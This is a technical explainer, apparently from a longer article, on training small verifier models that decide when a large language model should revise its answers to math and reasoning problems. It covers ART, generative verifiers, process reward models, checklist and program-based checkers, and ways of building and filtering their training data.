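Here $x$ is the problem, $y_j$ a right answer, $y_k$ a wrong answer and $r_\theta$ the score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all training pairs. A pair's loss is about 0.13 if the right answer scores 2 points higher than the wrong one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the Truster learns to rank two answers to the same problem without having to learn how likely either is to be right.

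Shridhar and colleagues built 15,000 training pairs from problems whose five sampled answers included both right and wrong ones. They did this instead of using real pairs of first answers and revisions, the natural choice, because in 80% of those pairs both answers ended in the same number.

### Results on GSM8K and StrategyQA

In the table, either the large model makes all the decisions or an Asker and the 13B Truster make them. ChatGPT is GPT-3.5 Turbo.

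| Test and large model | First answer | Large model decides | 7B Asker, Truster | 13B Asker, Truster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, LLaMA 70B | 59.74 | 60.43 | 61.94 | 63.85 |
| GSM8K, ChatGPT | 77.71 | 78.89 | 81.14 | 82.64 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4 | 91.88 | – | 93.45 | 94.08 |
| StrategyQA, LLaMA 70B | 74.45 | 75.74 | 76.12 | 78.44 |
| StrategyQA, ChatGPT | 73.58 | 74.89 | 74.04 | 75.86 |

The same Askers, trained on LLaMA 70B's answers, were used with all three large models. With the 13B Asker, ChatGPT got about 65 more of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems right than it did alone, and GPT-4 got 29 more. The net gain equalled about 10% of the initially wrong answers for LLaMA 70B, 22% for ChatGPT and 27% for GPT-4. Stronger models probably make better use of a second attempt.

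Shridhar and colleagues report no confidence intervals. The standard error of a single score is roughly 1 point on GSM8K and roughly 2 points on StrategyQA, which has about 458 test questions. A paired comparison would be more precise for LLaMA 70B with the 7B Asker on GSM8K, where the gain of 2.2 points looks doubtful by standard error alone, because both scores come from the same problems and most answers didn't change. The 7B Asker sent back 48% of the answers, or about 633, for revision. If four in five revisions repeated the old number, at most about 127 answers changed, and a net gain of 29 among them would arise by chance only about once in a hundred. ChatGPT's gains of 2 to 10 questions on StrategyQA could easily be noise.

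The paper's introduction contains the stronger claim that a 7B Asker outperforms the self-refinement of a model ten times larger by up to 5 points. On GSM8K, the 7B Asker leads LLaMA 70B's own decisions by about 1.5 points. The gap reaches 5 points only when the Asker also has 70 billion parameters.

StrategyQA also comes with facts for each question, such as that greyhounds are dogs and that dogs walk on four legs. ART puts these facts in the large model's prompt when the model revises an answer, so some of the gain on StrategyQA may come from the facts. Outside a dataset, someone would have to retrieve such facts first. Even with these facts, ChatGPT with the 7B Asker did slightly worse than ChatGPT deciding alone whether to revise.

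Most of the improvement on GSM8K comes from the Asker. The Truster adds 0.2 to 1.1 points in the GSM8K rows of the table and little on StrategyQA. Shridhar and colleagues argue that this is because a model can't rank two factual claims without knowing the facts, but can sometimes spot a reasoning error from the text alone.

Majority voting is a simple alternative to ART that needs no training. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each GSM8K problem three times and took the majority answer, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 82.5%, about what ART achieved with ChatGPT. With six answers, accuracy reached 85.3%. However, ART calls the large model less often because it revises only some answers.

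### Do the questions make the difference?

To test this, Shridhar and colleagues trained Askers to write only "Yes" or "No", with no subquestions. These models never called for a revision. Shridhar and colleagues relate this to a known tendency of language models to prefer their own predictions. That explanation fits poorly, because the small Askers were judging answers that a different model had written.

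Another possible explanation is the balance of labels in the training data. LLaMA 70B gets about 60% of GSM8K problems right, so "No" was probably the more common label. A model that can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones lowers its loss most by giving "No" a probability of around 0.6 every time. Since ART always takes the more probable word, it would then write "No" every time, even if the probability of "Yes" rose slightly for wrong answers. Sending back every answer for which the probability of "Yes" exceeded a lower threshold, such as 0.4, would have made use of that signal.

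Other researchers have trained verdict-only checkers that do flag answers. The verifiers that Cobbe and colleagues built in 2021 were verdict-only, though they ranked answers without using a threshold. In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2024), the checker decides when to revise, as in ART. Zhang and colleagues gave extra weight to the rarer label in training and chose the threshold that led to the highest final accuracy on a separate set of problems. The checker flagged 19.0% of the GSM8K answers of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 27.9% of those of Gemma 7B. On CommonsenseQA, it flagged only 3.0% and 0.6%, although about 30% and 33% of the answers were wrong. ART's result therefore doesn't hold for all verdict-only checkers, but weak ones do tend to flag few answers.

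The comparison in ART also doesn't separate the effect of asking subquestions from the effect of writing more. The Asker with subquestions writes a few dozen more words before its verdict, and those words might help even if they weren't questions. A fairer control would first write something else of the same length, such as its own solution to the problem.

Three further experiments changed the Asker's starting point or its data. Shridhar and colleagues replaced LLaMA with MetaMath, a version of it that had already trained on more than 250,000 mathematics examples. With LLaMA 70B as the large model and no Truster, the results were:

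| Asker | Share of answers sent back | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 48% | 61.33 |
| MetaMath 7B | 35% | 62.31 |
| LLaMA 13B | 36% | 62.74 |
| MetaMath 13B | 27% | 64.06 |

An Asker that is better at mathematics triggers fewer revisions, and those revisions help more, so asking questions evidently doesn't replace the ability to solve the problem.

The second experiment trained Askers on their own answers instead of LLaMA 70B's. This made little difference for the 13B Asker, but with the 7B Asker, it lowered LLaMA 70B's accuracy after revision from 61.33 to 59.21, below its score of 59.74 without revision. When ChatGPT was the large model, the source of the training answers barely mattered, presumably because neither set of answers resembles ChatGPT's.

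Finally, they trained single models to ask, decide and revise in one pass. These did worse than models of the same size with ordinary fine-tuning on solutions.

### When revising pays

Whether revision helps depends on the starting accuracy $a$, the share of first answers that are right, and on four other quantities. The checker flags a share $r$ of the wrong answers and a share $f$ of the right ones. When the large model revises the flagged answers, it corrects a wrong one with probability $p$ and makes a right one wrong with probability $b$.

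Out of all answers, $(1-a)$ are wrong, $(1-a)r$ are wrong and flagged, and $(1-a)rp$ go from wrong to right. In the same way, $afb$ go from right to wrong. Accuracy after revision is therefore

$$A = a + (1-a)\,r\,p - a\,f\,b$$

With invented values of $a = 0.78$, $r = 0.6$, $f = 0.2$, $p = 0.4$ and $b = 0.15$, repairs add 0.053 to accuracy and breakages subtract 0.023, which raises it to 0.809. If every answer is revised, $r$ and $f$ are both 1, so repairs add 0.088 but breakages subtract 0.117, and accuracy drops to 0.751. The value of $p$ is realistic for the large models of 2023, since GPT-3.5 repaired about 35% of its wrong GSM8K answers when the answer key was used to identify them. The calculation assumes that $p$ and $b$ stay the same when the checker flags more answers, which is only roughly true. A checker may well flag the right answers with the weakest reasoning first, and those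 are easier to break.

Revision pays whenever

$$\frac{r}{f} > \frac{a\,b}{(1-a)\,p}$$

With the invented values, the checker improves accuracy if it flags wrong answers at more than 1.3 times the rate of right ones, and it flags them at 3 times the rate. If the large model improves until $a = 0.95$ and nothing else changes, the required ratio rises to 7.1 because there are many more right answers that revision could make wrong, so the same checker would lower accuracy.

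A Truster affects accuracy by undoing some of the revisions. If it keeps 90% of the repairs and lets through half of the breakages (also invented figures), accuracy rises from 0.809 to 0.816. The Truster can help only where an answer has changed, which fits the small gains in ART.

Other papers use similar formulas. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) splits self-correction into the chance of keeping a right answer and the chance of fixing a wrong one, which are $1-b$ and $p$ when the model revises everything. *S²R* (2025) directly measures the share of wrong answers that end up right, $rp$, and the share of right answers that end up wrong, $fb$. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that over many rounds of revision on a single question, the chance of a right answer approaches $p/(p+b)$, whatever its starting value. With the invented values, this limit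 is 0.73, so a model that starts at 0.78 and revises everything keeps getting worse.

Shridhar and colleagues found that accuracy peaked for both ChatGPT and LLaMA 70B when about 30 to 35% of answers were sent back for revision, and that revising every answer was worse than revising none. That range isn't a general target. A perfect checker would send back only the wrong answers, which were 22% of ChatGPT's and 40% of LLaMA 70B's, and the MetaMath 13B Asker got the best result in its group while sending back 27%.

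Zhang and colleagues trained small models to revise their own wrong answers, then varied only the checker that decided when to revise. Gemma 7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 36.3% to 36.7% with its own trained checker, to 42.5% with GPT-4 as the checker, and to 47.4% with the answer key. The small model had learned to revise, but it missed most of the possible gain because its checker couldn't find the wrong answers.

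In another test, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model started at 42.7% accuracy. Using its own checker brought it to 42.8%, but using GPT-3.5 as the checker lowered it to 31.5%, even though GPT-3.5 had the better F1 score (59.7 against 47.3). F1 combines how many errors a checker finds with how often its flags are correct. The formula helps to explain the drop. With the answer key as the checker, accuracy rose by 8.7 points, so $p$ was only about 0.15. Even if GPT-3.5 had flagged every wrong answer, the repairs couldn't have added more than 8.7 points. For accuracy to fall by 11.2 points overall, the system must have turned between a quarter and a half of the right answers into wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues had trained the reviser only on wrong answers, so it had probably learned to find a mistake in any answer it received, including right answers flagged by mistake.

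The same weak checker helped more in choosing among several answers than in deciding whether to revise one. Using it to decide when to revise raised Llama 2's accuracy from 37.2% to 37.5%. When Llama 2 instead wrote ten answers and the checker's scores weighted a vote among them, accuracy rose to 44.3%, though part of that gain comes from the voting itself.

### What the training costs

Since GSM8K has training data, one could also fine-tune the large model directly. Fine-tuning LLaMA 70B gives 63.2%, close to the 63.85% it reaches without fine-tuning when a 13B Asker and the Truster assist it. Shridhar and colleagues claim that training the Truster is 10 times cheaper than fine-tuning the 70B model, and training both small models 5 times cheaper, but their own figures don't match this.

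| Model trained | Operations | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7B Asker | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| 13B Truster | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 4 |
| LLaMA 70B, fine-tuned | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 75 |

The Truster uses 5 times fewer operations and about 19 times fewer GPU hours. The Asker and Truster together use 3.3 times fewer operations and about 15 times fewer GPU hours. Only the 7B Asker on its own uses 10 times fewer operations.

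The comparison also mixes two systems. The 13B Asker matched the fine-tuned model, but the compute figures are for the 7B Asker, with which LLaMA 70B reached only 61.94%. If training a 13B Asker takes as much compute as training the Truster, the saving falls to a factor of 2.5 in operations and about 9 in GPU hours.

These figures also cover only training, and LLaMA 70B first had to write about 35,000 answers. At 100 tokens per answer and the usual two operations per parameter for each token, writing them takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, slightly more than training both small models. The stronger argument for ART is probably that it doesn't change the large model. The model keeps its other abilities, which fine-tuning on one dataset can weaken, and the method works with models such as GPT-4 that outsiders could use but not retrain.

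### Models that already check themselves

The large models in ART wrote a short solution and stopped. Reasoning models, which became common from late 2024, are trained to write long chains of thought and often recheck their steps before they answer, so an outside checker has less to do. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning and let them continue. Every model sometimes recovered, but only DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, showed no appreciable drop in accuracy. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that adding self-correction steps only marginally improved the results of DeepSeek-V3, which it classes as a reasoning model.

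Even reasoning models can be bad at judging finished answers, especially their own, which is a reason to use a separate checker. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B caught the flaw in another model's faulty reasoning 44.1% of the time, but caught flaws in its own reasoning only 17.3% of the time.

Tests of ART's full recipe on reasoning models are hard to find. The closest studies of 2026 train small checkers to trigger or guide revision, but without subquestions. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) had the reasoning model Qwen3-4B answer questions and then test some of its answers with at least two checks, such as substituting the answer back into the equations. A small gate with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters decided which answers to test. It learned from records of whether testing had turned a wrong answer into a right one, so it predicted whether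 a revision would succeed, which is more relevant to the decision than whether the answer is wrong.

We can work out $p$ and $b$ for a recent model from their results with no gate, where the model tests every answer. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| | MATH500 | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right ($a$) | 59.0% | 93.4% | 76.5% |
| Wrong answers repaired ($p$) | 46% | 19% | 8% |
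| Right answers broken ($b$) | 3.7% | 1.3% | 7.8% |
| Accuracy after testing every answer | 75.5% | 93.4% | 72.3% |
| Ratio $r/f$ needed to break even | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.4 |

On the mathematics problems, the model rarely changes a right answer to a wrong one. On MATH500, even a gate that chose at random which answers to test would raise accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, the model is about as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as to correct a wrong one. Most answers are already right, so testing every answer lowers accuracy.

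With the 1.7B gate, accuracy was 76.3% on MATH500 and 94.5% on GSM8K, where the gate selected only 3% of the answers. Most of the improvement had little to do with judging an argument, because Dip and colleagues had limited the first attempt to 4,096 tokens and some attempts ran out of room. On GSM8K, 38 of the 1,319 attempts were incomplete. Testing them raised their accuracy from 15.8% to 52.6%, a difference of 14 problems that accounts for the whole gain. Among the complete attempts, accuracy was the same with and without the gate. A simple formula based on signs such as the length of the attempt and whether it had finished did almost as well as the trained gates. When Dip and colleagues doubled the limit for the first attempt, the model scored 76.0% on MATH500 and 94.5% on GSM8K without a second look, using fewer tokens in total.

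Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, got more from a trained checker. Their checker gives a verdict and explains what is wrong, and a Qwen3-8B generator then revises its answer, for up to 20 rounds. The checker learns from a teacher, which is the same model with the correct solution added to its prompt, making errors much easier to find. The checker writes its own feedback and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher would assign to it. On hard mathematics problems, the generator's final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained 8B checker and 20.6% with an untrained one. With smaller trained checkers, it was 26.4% (4B) and 21.7% (1.7B).

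Wu and Raghunathan found that training the checker on verdicts alone helped only a little. This fits the idea that a checker should write more than one word, although their checker writes criticism rather than questions. When they supplied perfect verdicts in place of the checker's own, the untrained checker's comments added 5.2 points over a bare statement that the answer seemed wrong, and the trained checker's comments added another 3.2. So what a checker writes can raise $p$ as well as improve $r$ and $f$. The subquestions from ART's Asker may also do both, since the large model sees them when it revises, but Shridhar and colleagues didn't separate the two effects.

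Plain fine-tuning on the teacher's written feedback, the method closest to how ART trains its Asker, brought no gain in this study. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that a student trained on the teacher's text struggles once its own wording departs from that text, but they don't claim this holds generally, and other training methods do work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task.

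Wu and Raghunathan chose problems that the generator solved less than 20% of the time. With $a$ that low, few answers are right to begin with, so a checker can reject freely and its false alarms will do almost no harm. The generators in ART were right 60 to 92% of the time on GSM8K, so a checker that rejected as freely there would do much more harm.

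## Building the training data and choosing what the checker writes

Developers have to decide what the checker will write before they collect training data, because each kind of output needs something different from the teacher. The simplest checker gives only a score. A second kind writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and a third answers a list of questions about the solution. In the fourth, a large model writes a program that does the checking. This table shows an invented output of each kind for 720 dollars, the wrong answer to the shoes problem.

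| Design | What the trainer needs | Output for the answer 720 |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | A right-or-wrong label for each solution | 0.08 |
| Reasoning, then verdict | A written check of each solution, and the label | "Three children get two pairs each, so John buys six pairs. The solution charges 60 dollars for each of twelve shoes, but that is the price of a pair. Incorrect." |
| List of questions | Questions about each problem, and their answers for each solution | "Does it find the number of pairs? No. Does it charge 60 dollars per pair? No. Is the arithmetic correct? Yes." |
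| Program | Labelled solutions, and a large model to write the code | 720 = 2 × 3 × 60 is false |

### A score alone

A checker that only gives scores doesn't need a teacher, because an answer key can supply the labels. It reads the problem, the solution and a question asking whether the answer is correct, and its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the next word. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared this with the older method of adding a separate output layer for the score. The two did about equally well, though the next-word method did slightly better.

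The drawback is that a label doesn't explain why an answer is wrong. The student learns that 720 is wrong, but has to work out from thousands of other labels that the number of pairs matters. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test problems, Tim subscribes to two streaming services that cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution gives a total of 8 dollars instead of 16, a misreading of "each" much like the one in the solution to the shoes problem. A checker that only gives scores assigned this solution a 0.999 probability of being right.

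Producing a score can take very little compute, though. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, trained a classifier with about 300,000 parameters to detect flawed reasoning in the step-by-step answers of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. An existing language model, not included in the classifier's parameter count, first turns the text into 384 numbers, and seven more numbers describe the text's form, such as its length and the number of steps. The classifier turns these into a score in 5 to 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, about 100 times faster than using a large model as the judge. On held-out answers, it reached a macro F1 of 0.86, which is the average of its F1 scores on flawed and sound reasoning.

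That figure measures agreement with labels derived from large models' scores. Three models gave each reasoning step 1 point, half a point or none, and Advani labeled the reasoning flawed if the average fell below 0.8. In the shoes problem, a three-step solution with one serious mistake averages 0.67 and counts as flawed. The same work spread over six steps, with one of them wrong, would average 0.83 and count as sound. The classifier therefore learned to predict whether the judges' average would fall below 0.8, and the number of steps, one of its inputs, directly affects that. Advani also split the data by answer, apparently not by question, so different models' answers to the same question could end up in both the training and the test data. Holding out whole questions would be a stricter test.

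Scores alone may be enough when the checker has a reference answer to compare with. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trains such checkers without written reasoning and uses their confidence as the reward in reinforcement learning. But most uses of a small checker have no reference answer.

### Written reasoning, then a verdict

For the second design, a teacher writes a check of each solution, ending in "Yes" or "No", and the student learns to write such checks. The same student can write several different checks of one solution, so Zhang and colleagues average over them:

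$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ the solution, $v_i$ the $i$-th written check, $K$ the number of checks, and $p_\theta$ the probability that the student assigns to "Yes" after writing that check. Suppose the student writes three checks of the answer 720. Two account for the pairs, and the probabilities of "Yes" after them are 0.02 and 0.05. The third does not, and the probability after it is 0.95. The average is 0.34, low enough for the right answer to rank above 720 if it scores well.

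The students were Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 training problems, and Zhang and colleagues kept up to 16 right and 16 wrong ones per problem. Gemini also wrote the checks, so the teacher was no stronger than the model that wrote the solutions. But its prompt for writing checks included another solution that reached the correct answer. The students never saw this reference solution. Training on checks written with it worked clearly better than training on checks written without it.

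Gemini solved 73% of the GSM8K test problems at the first attempt. When the 9-billion-parameter student chose the best of 16 solutions, this rose to 93.4%. The student scored each solution by averaging 32 checks, which meant writing up to 512 checks per problem. The student also beat Gemini as a checker, with the same number of checks but no reference solution.

Zhang and colleagues compared a checker that writes out its checks with one that gives only scores, using four mathematics tests from MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Both checkers had trained only on grade-school problems. The one that writes did better by 0.5 points on elementary mathematics, 1.3 on high-school mathematics, 3.1 on college mathematics and 3.5 on abstract algebra. Writing seems to help more on harder questions, although none of these gains is large given the extra computation.

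In the streaming problem, the trained student calculated that the two services cost 20 dollars before the discount and 16 after it, and rejected the solution. It had learned to write "Expected Answer" before the calculation, presumably because the teacher was copying from a reference solution. The student has no reference solution, so it has to solve the step itself. This makes the design hard for a small model and helps explain why adding correct solutions to the training mix also improved the checkers.

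A right verdict can also come with a wrong explanation. In another example, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the solution mistakenly divides 90 by 7.5 hours to find the share of time spent editing. The student catches this error, but it also rejects the previous step for failing to convert 90 minutes to hours, when that step had already used 1.5 hours. Such checks could mislead anyone who reads them to learn what went wrong.

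Later work needed far less data. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained checkers called ThinkPRM on 1,000 written checks. A process reward model, or PRM, is a checker that judges every step of a solution, not just its final answer. Some PRMs give only a verdict on each step, while others, including ThinkPRM, first write out their reasoning about the step. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains both kinds.

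The solutions came from PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked each step of model-written solutions as right or wrong. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, wrote the checks. Khalifa and colleagues kept a check only if it gave a readable verdict on every step, matched the human marks on all of them and stayed within 4,096 tokens. The 1,000 checks they used cover about 8,000 steps and average 1,037 tokens. Training the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, took half an hour on four graphics cards.

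For comparison, the same models were trained to score steps without writing, using all 712,000 marks in PRM800K. The 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM beat its score-only counterpart by up to 8 F1 points on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in solutions to mathematics problems. When the 1.5-billion-parameter version guided a generator's search for solutions, it led by about 5 points, or five of 100 problems. Written checks also led by 8 points on 86 physics questions (about seven questions) and by 4.5 points on 200 programming problems (nine problems). The evidence outside mathematics is promising but limited, because these two tests were small.

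The students were already reasoning models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A thousand examples can't have taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason about mathematics. Before the extra training, many of the students' attempts at checking contained no usable verdict, because the model solved the problem from scratch, repeated itself or reached the length limit. The smallest student gained over 70 F1 points, and much of that gain must come from learning to complete the check in the required format. A student not already trained to reason would probably need much more data.

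Khalifa and colleagues mention two weaknesses. The checker's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to set a threshold for doubtful cases. The checker also becomes more likely to reject later steps once it has called one wrong.

### A list of questions

A checker of the third kind answers specific questions about a solution, usually with yes or no. The clearest evidence that a small model can learn this comes from a different part of *Generative Verifiers*. One task was to take the last letter of each name in a list, so that "Jacob, Vivian" gives "b, n". The questions are whether the answer has one letter per name, whether "b" is the last letter of "Jacob", whether "n" is the last letter of "Vivian", and finally whether the whole answer is correct. On this task and a similar one about sorting words, using a 2-billion-parameter checker to choose among several attempts raised average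 accuracy from 5% to 45.3%, only slightly below what a perfect checker would have achieved.

The test lists were longer than those in the training data, so the student had not just memorised answers. But a program wrote all the training questions and answered them without mistakes, and each question was about one letter or one pair of words. It is harder to tell whether the solution to the shoes problem finds the number of pairs, because the student has to understand what 12 refers to.

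For ordinary problems, a large model can write the questions. In RocketEval, a 2025 system by Wei, Wen and colleagues, a strong model writes a checklist and a small one grades answers against it. *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) describes RocketEval's checklist items as yes-or-no questions, which the system reweights to produce the final score. The large model needs only the problem to write the list, so the same list can be used for any number of solutions. This saves a lot if the generator attempts each problem many times, but little if it answers each one once.

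The simplest way to combine the checker's answers is to accept a solution only if it passes every question. If the checker answers each question correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, a right solution passes four questions with probability $0.95^4 = 0.81$ and ten questions with probability $0.95^{10} = 0.60$. Long lists therefore reject many right solutions. Counting the passes instead can let wrong solutions through. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) includes a prompt asking the judge to answer every question on a checklist and then give a score from 1 to 5, with 4 for responses that meet most of the criteria. This may suit an essay, but on a list of ten questions the answer 720 could fail only the two about pairs and still get a 4.

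Weights are a compromise. The score is then

$$s = \sum_i w_i a_i$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if the solution passes question $i$ and 0 if it fails, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Suppose the questions are whether the solution finds the number of pairs, charges 60 dollars per pair, counts three children and multiplies correctly. The answer 720 fails the first two and passes the others. Equal weights give it 0.5, while weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 give it 0.2. A trainer can fit such weights to labelled solutions, as long as the same kinds of question recur from problem to problem.

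A small model could also write the list, as the Asker in ART does. ART's training data has only one label for each solution as a whole. In the list design, a teacher would also answer every question for every solution, so the student would learn directly that 720 fails the question about pairs. The trainer could then discard individual wrong answers and keep the rest of the list.

Much work on checklists involves no training. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) gathers ten published methods into one library and sorts their ways of writing criteria into five strategies. The checklist scores agreed significantly with human preferences and quality ratings, which supports checklists as a format for judging. But the library uses prompts, so it doesn't show how well a small student model would learn to write the lists.

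### A generated program

The fourth design, *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), needs no student. A large model reads labelled solutions and writes several sets of short Python functions, each of which tests one property. In each of 20 rounds, a search picks the most promising set, shows the large model some right answers that the set rejected and some wrong ones that it accepted, and has the model diagnose the errors and write up to three revised sets. The search scores each set by adding two bonuses to its F1 score, one if it has rarely tried to improve the set and one if the set correctly classifies more than half of the right answers and more than half of the wrong ones, and subtracting a penalty for each function. The final sets contained one to six functions.

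For the shoes problem, a first draft might test whether every equation in the solution holds and whether the total is a whole number of dollars. The wrong answer, 720, passes both tests. A function that computes 2 × 3 × 60 would reject it, but writing that function requires solving the problem, and it is useless for any other. A middle option is to flag any number that the problem doesn't mention. This catches the solution's assumption that the two shoes in a pair are paid for separately, but it also wrongly flags solutions that correctly use the seven days of a week.

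Programs do better where a right answer has a definite structure, as in ComplexFuncBench, which tests whether a model can call a series of software functions with the right inputs. The table gives F1 scores for how well the programs predicted which answers were right. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers that guided the search, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote a second set.

| Model that wrote the programs | First draft, GPT-4.1's answers | After search, GPT-4.1's answers | After search, Flash-Lite's answers |
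|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.7 | 62.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 47.9 | 84.9 | 55.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 |

GPT-5.4's gain of 55.0 points is the largest that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report. However, the scores on GPT-4.1's answers appear to come from the same labelled answers that guided the search, so they overstate how well the programs would do on new ones. On Flash-Lite's answers, GPT-5.4's programs fell from 85.1 to 49.7. Claude Haiku's programs and most of the first drafts also scored 49.7. If a third of the answers were right, accepting every answer would give an F1 score of about 50, so these programs were probably accepting everything.

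Results on the other benchmarks were uneven too. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the search left Claude Haiku's score at 37.8. On the mathematics competition AIME, GPT-5.4's programs kept most of their accuracy on the second generator's answers, scoring 74.8 compared with 80.1. Programs take almost no compute to run and always give the same verdict on the same answer, and a person can read exactly what they test. Anyone who uses them should first try them on new answers from the generator they will check.

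### Collecting answers and balancing them

The same advice holds for training a student. The wrong answers it trains on should come from the generator whose work it will check, since different models make different mistakes. An answer key can be used to label the generator's answers as right or wrong. If the generator is right 95% of the time, 50 solutions to a problem contain only 2.5 wrong ones on average. In practice, most of the wrong solutions come from a few hard problems, and many easy problems have none. To collect more wrong solutions, the trainer can switch to harder problems or sample more solutions.

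Zhang and colleagues trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. This helps keep a weak student from accepting every solution, as the Askers trained without subquestions did. The limit of 16 right and 16 wrong solutions per problem helps keep the student from predicting the label from the problem alone, which it could do if easy problems came only with right solutions and hard ones only with wrong ones.

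Balanced training changes the meaning of the score. A student that has seen as many wrong solutions as right ones will be too suspicious of a generator that is usually right. If the score $s$ is an accurate probability on balanced data, and a share $a$ of the generator's answers is right, Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)(1-a)}$$

With $s = 0.2$ and $a = 0.9$, this is 0.18 divided by 0.26, or 0.69, so an answer that scores only 0.2 is still more likely to be right than wrong. The correction doesn't change how several answers to one problem rank, but it matters a great deal when answers are sent back based on a fixed threshold.

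### Filtering what the teacher writes

Next the teacher writes its questions or reasoning about each solution, and some of this will be wrong. Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, measured how much of a teacher's error a student copies, using questions about family relations. A language model often can't name a person's child but can recognise the same relation when the sentence runs from child to parent. Seo and Lim used several ways of scoring candidate names to produce labels of very different quality, then trained students with 0.6 billion parameters to name the child. In this table, a program matched each student's output to the most similar name on a fixed list.

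| How the teachers chose the label | Labels that are right | Student's answers that are right | Student's answers that match its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the child's name after the parent's | 53.6% | 53.1% | 97.7% |
| The same, corrected for how common the name is | 75.2% | 74.0% | 97.4% |
| Scoring the parent's name after the child's | 90.7% | 88.9% | 97.7% |

The students reproduced about 97% of their labels whether half or nine tenths of those labels were right. Before the matching, 80 to 85% of the outputs in these rows were identical to the label, and the rest presumably contained slips such as misspellings. The questions came from the training data and asked about facts that a student can only memorise. A checker has to judge solutions it hasn't seen, where random errors in the labels may partly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues found that several checks of each solution made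 better training data than one, and they suspect this stops the student from learning the errors of any single check. Systematic errors, such as always reading "60 dollars each" as the price of one shoe, don't cancel out.

Seo and Lim's results also show that it helps to ask the teacher in whatever form it answers best. The first and last rows contain the same facts and differ only in the direction of the sentence. Giving the teacher a reference solution helps in a similar way when it writes checks.

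The basic filter discards every check whose verdict contradicts the known answer. However, a teacher that guesses between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time, so half of its guesses pass. If the teacher understands a share $q$ of the solutions and guesses on the rest, then $q + (1-q)/2$ of its checks pass, and the share of guesses among them is $(1-q)/(1+q)$. With $q = 0.6$, a quarter of the checks that pass are guesses. Zhang and colleagues therefore supplied reference solutions as well as filtering the checks.

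Zhang and colleagues also looked at whether several checks of the same solution agreed. For example, the answer key marks the solution that reaches 360 as right, even though it mistakes six pairs for six single shoes. If the teacher writes four checks, three might reject the solution and one might praise it. The basic filter keeps only the one that praises it, which is the worst of the four. Their agreement filter keeps checks only from solutions where more than half of the verdicts match the answer key, so it drops this solution. It also catches the reverse case, where the program that compares answers with the key rejects a right answer because of its format. But it also removes solutions that most of the teacher's checks get wrong, so if the teacher usually accepts 720, the student never sees that example, which is the one it most needs.

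Filtering checks by labels for individual steps is stricter than filtering by the final answer alone. The solutions in ThinkPRM's training data have 9.5 steps on average, so a teacher that guesses the location of the first error in a wrong solution will usually fail. Khalifa and colleagues built two larger training sets, one of 65,000 checks that matched the human labels on every step and one of 128,000 that matched only on the final answer. The smaller set produced a substantially better checker. If the steps have no labels, they suggest having a model finish the solution many times from each step and recording how often it reaches the right answer. In the shoe problem, few attempts would reach the right answer of 360 after the step that mistakes two pairs for four shoes to pay for.

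Some problems have no answer key. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, tested what a model can do alone in that case. Their Qwen3 models wrote up to eight solutions to each question, judged them, and trained on the ones they accepted. With one filter, the model judged only whether the solution was correct. The other required a solution to pass three checks. In the first, the model reconstructed the question from the solution alone and compared it with the original. For example, a model might reconstruct a question about shoes at 60 dollars each from the solution that leads to 720, but the original gives a price per pair. In the second check, the model looked for errors of fact and logic, and in the third, it judged whether the solution was correct. Both filters repeated every judgement five times, and a solution had to pass all five.

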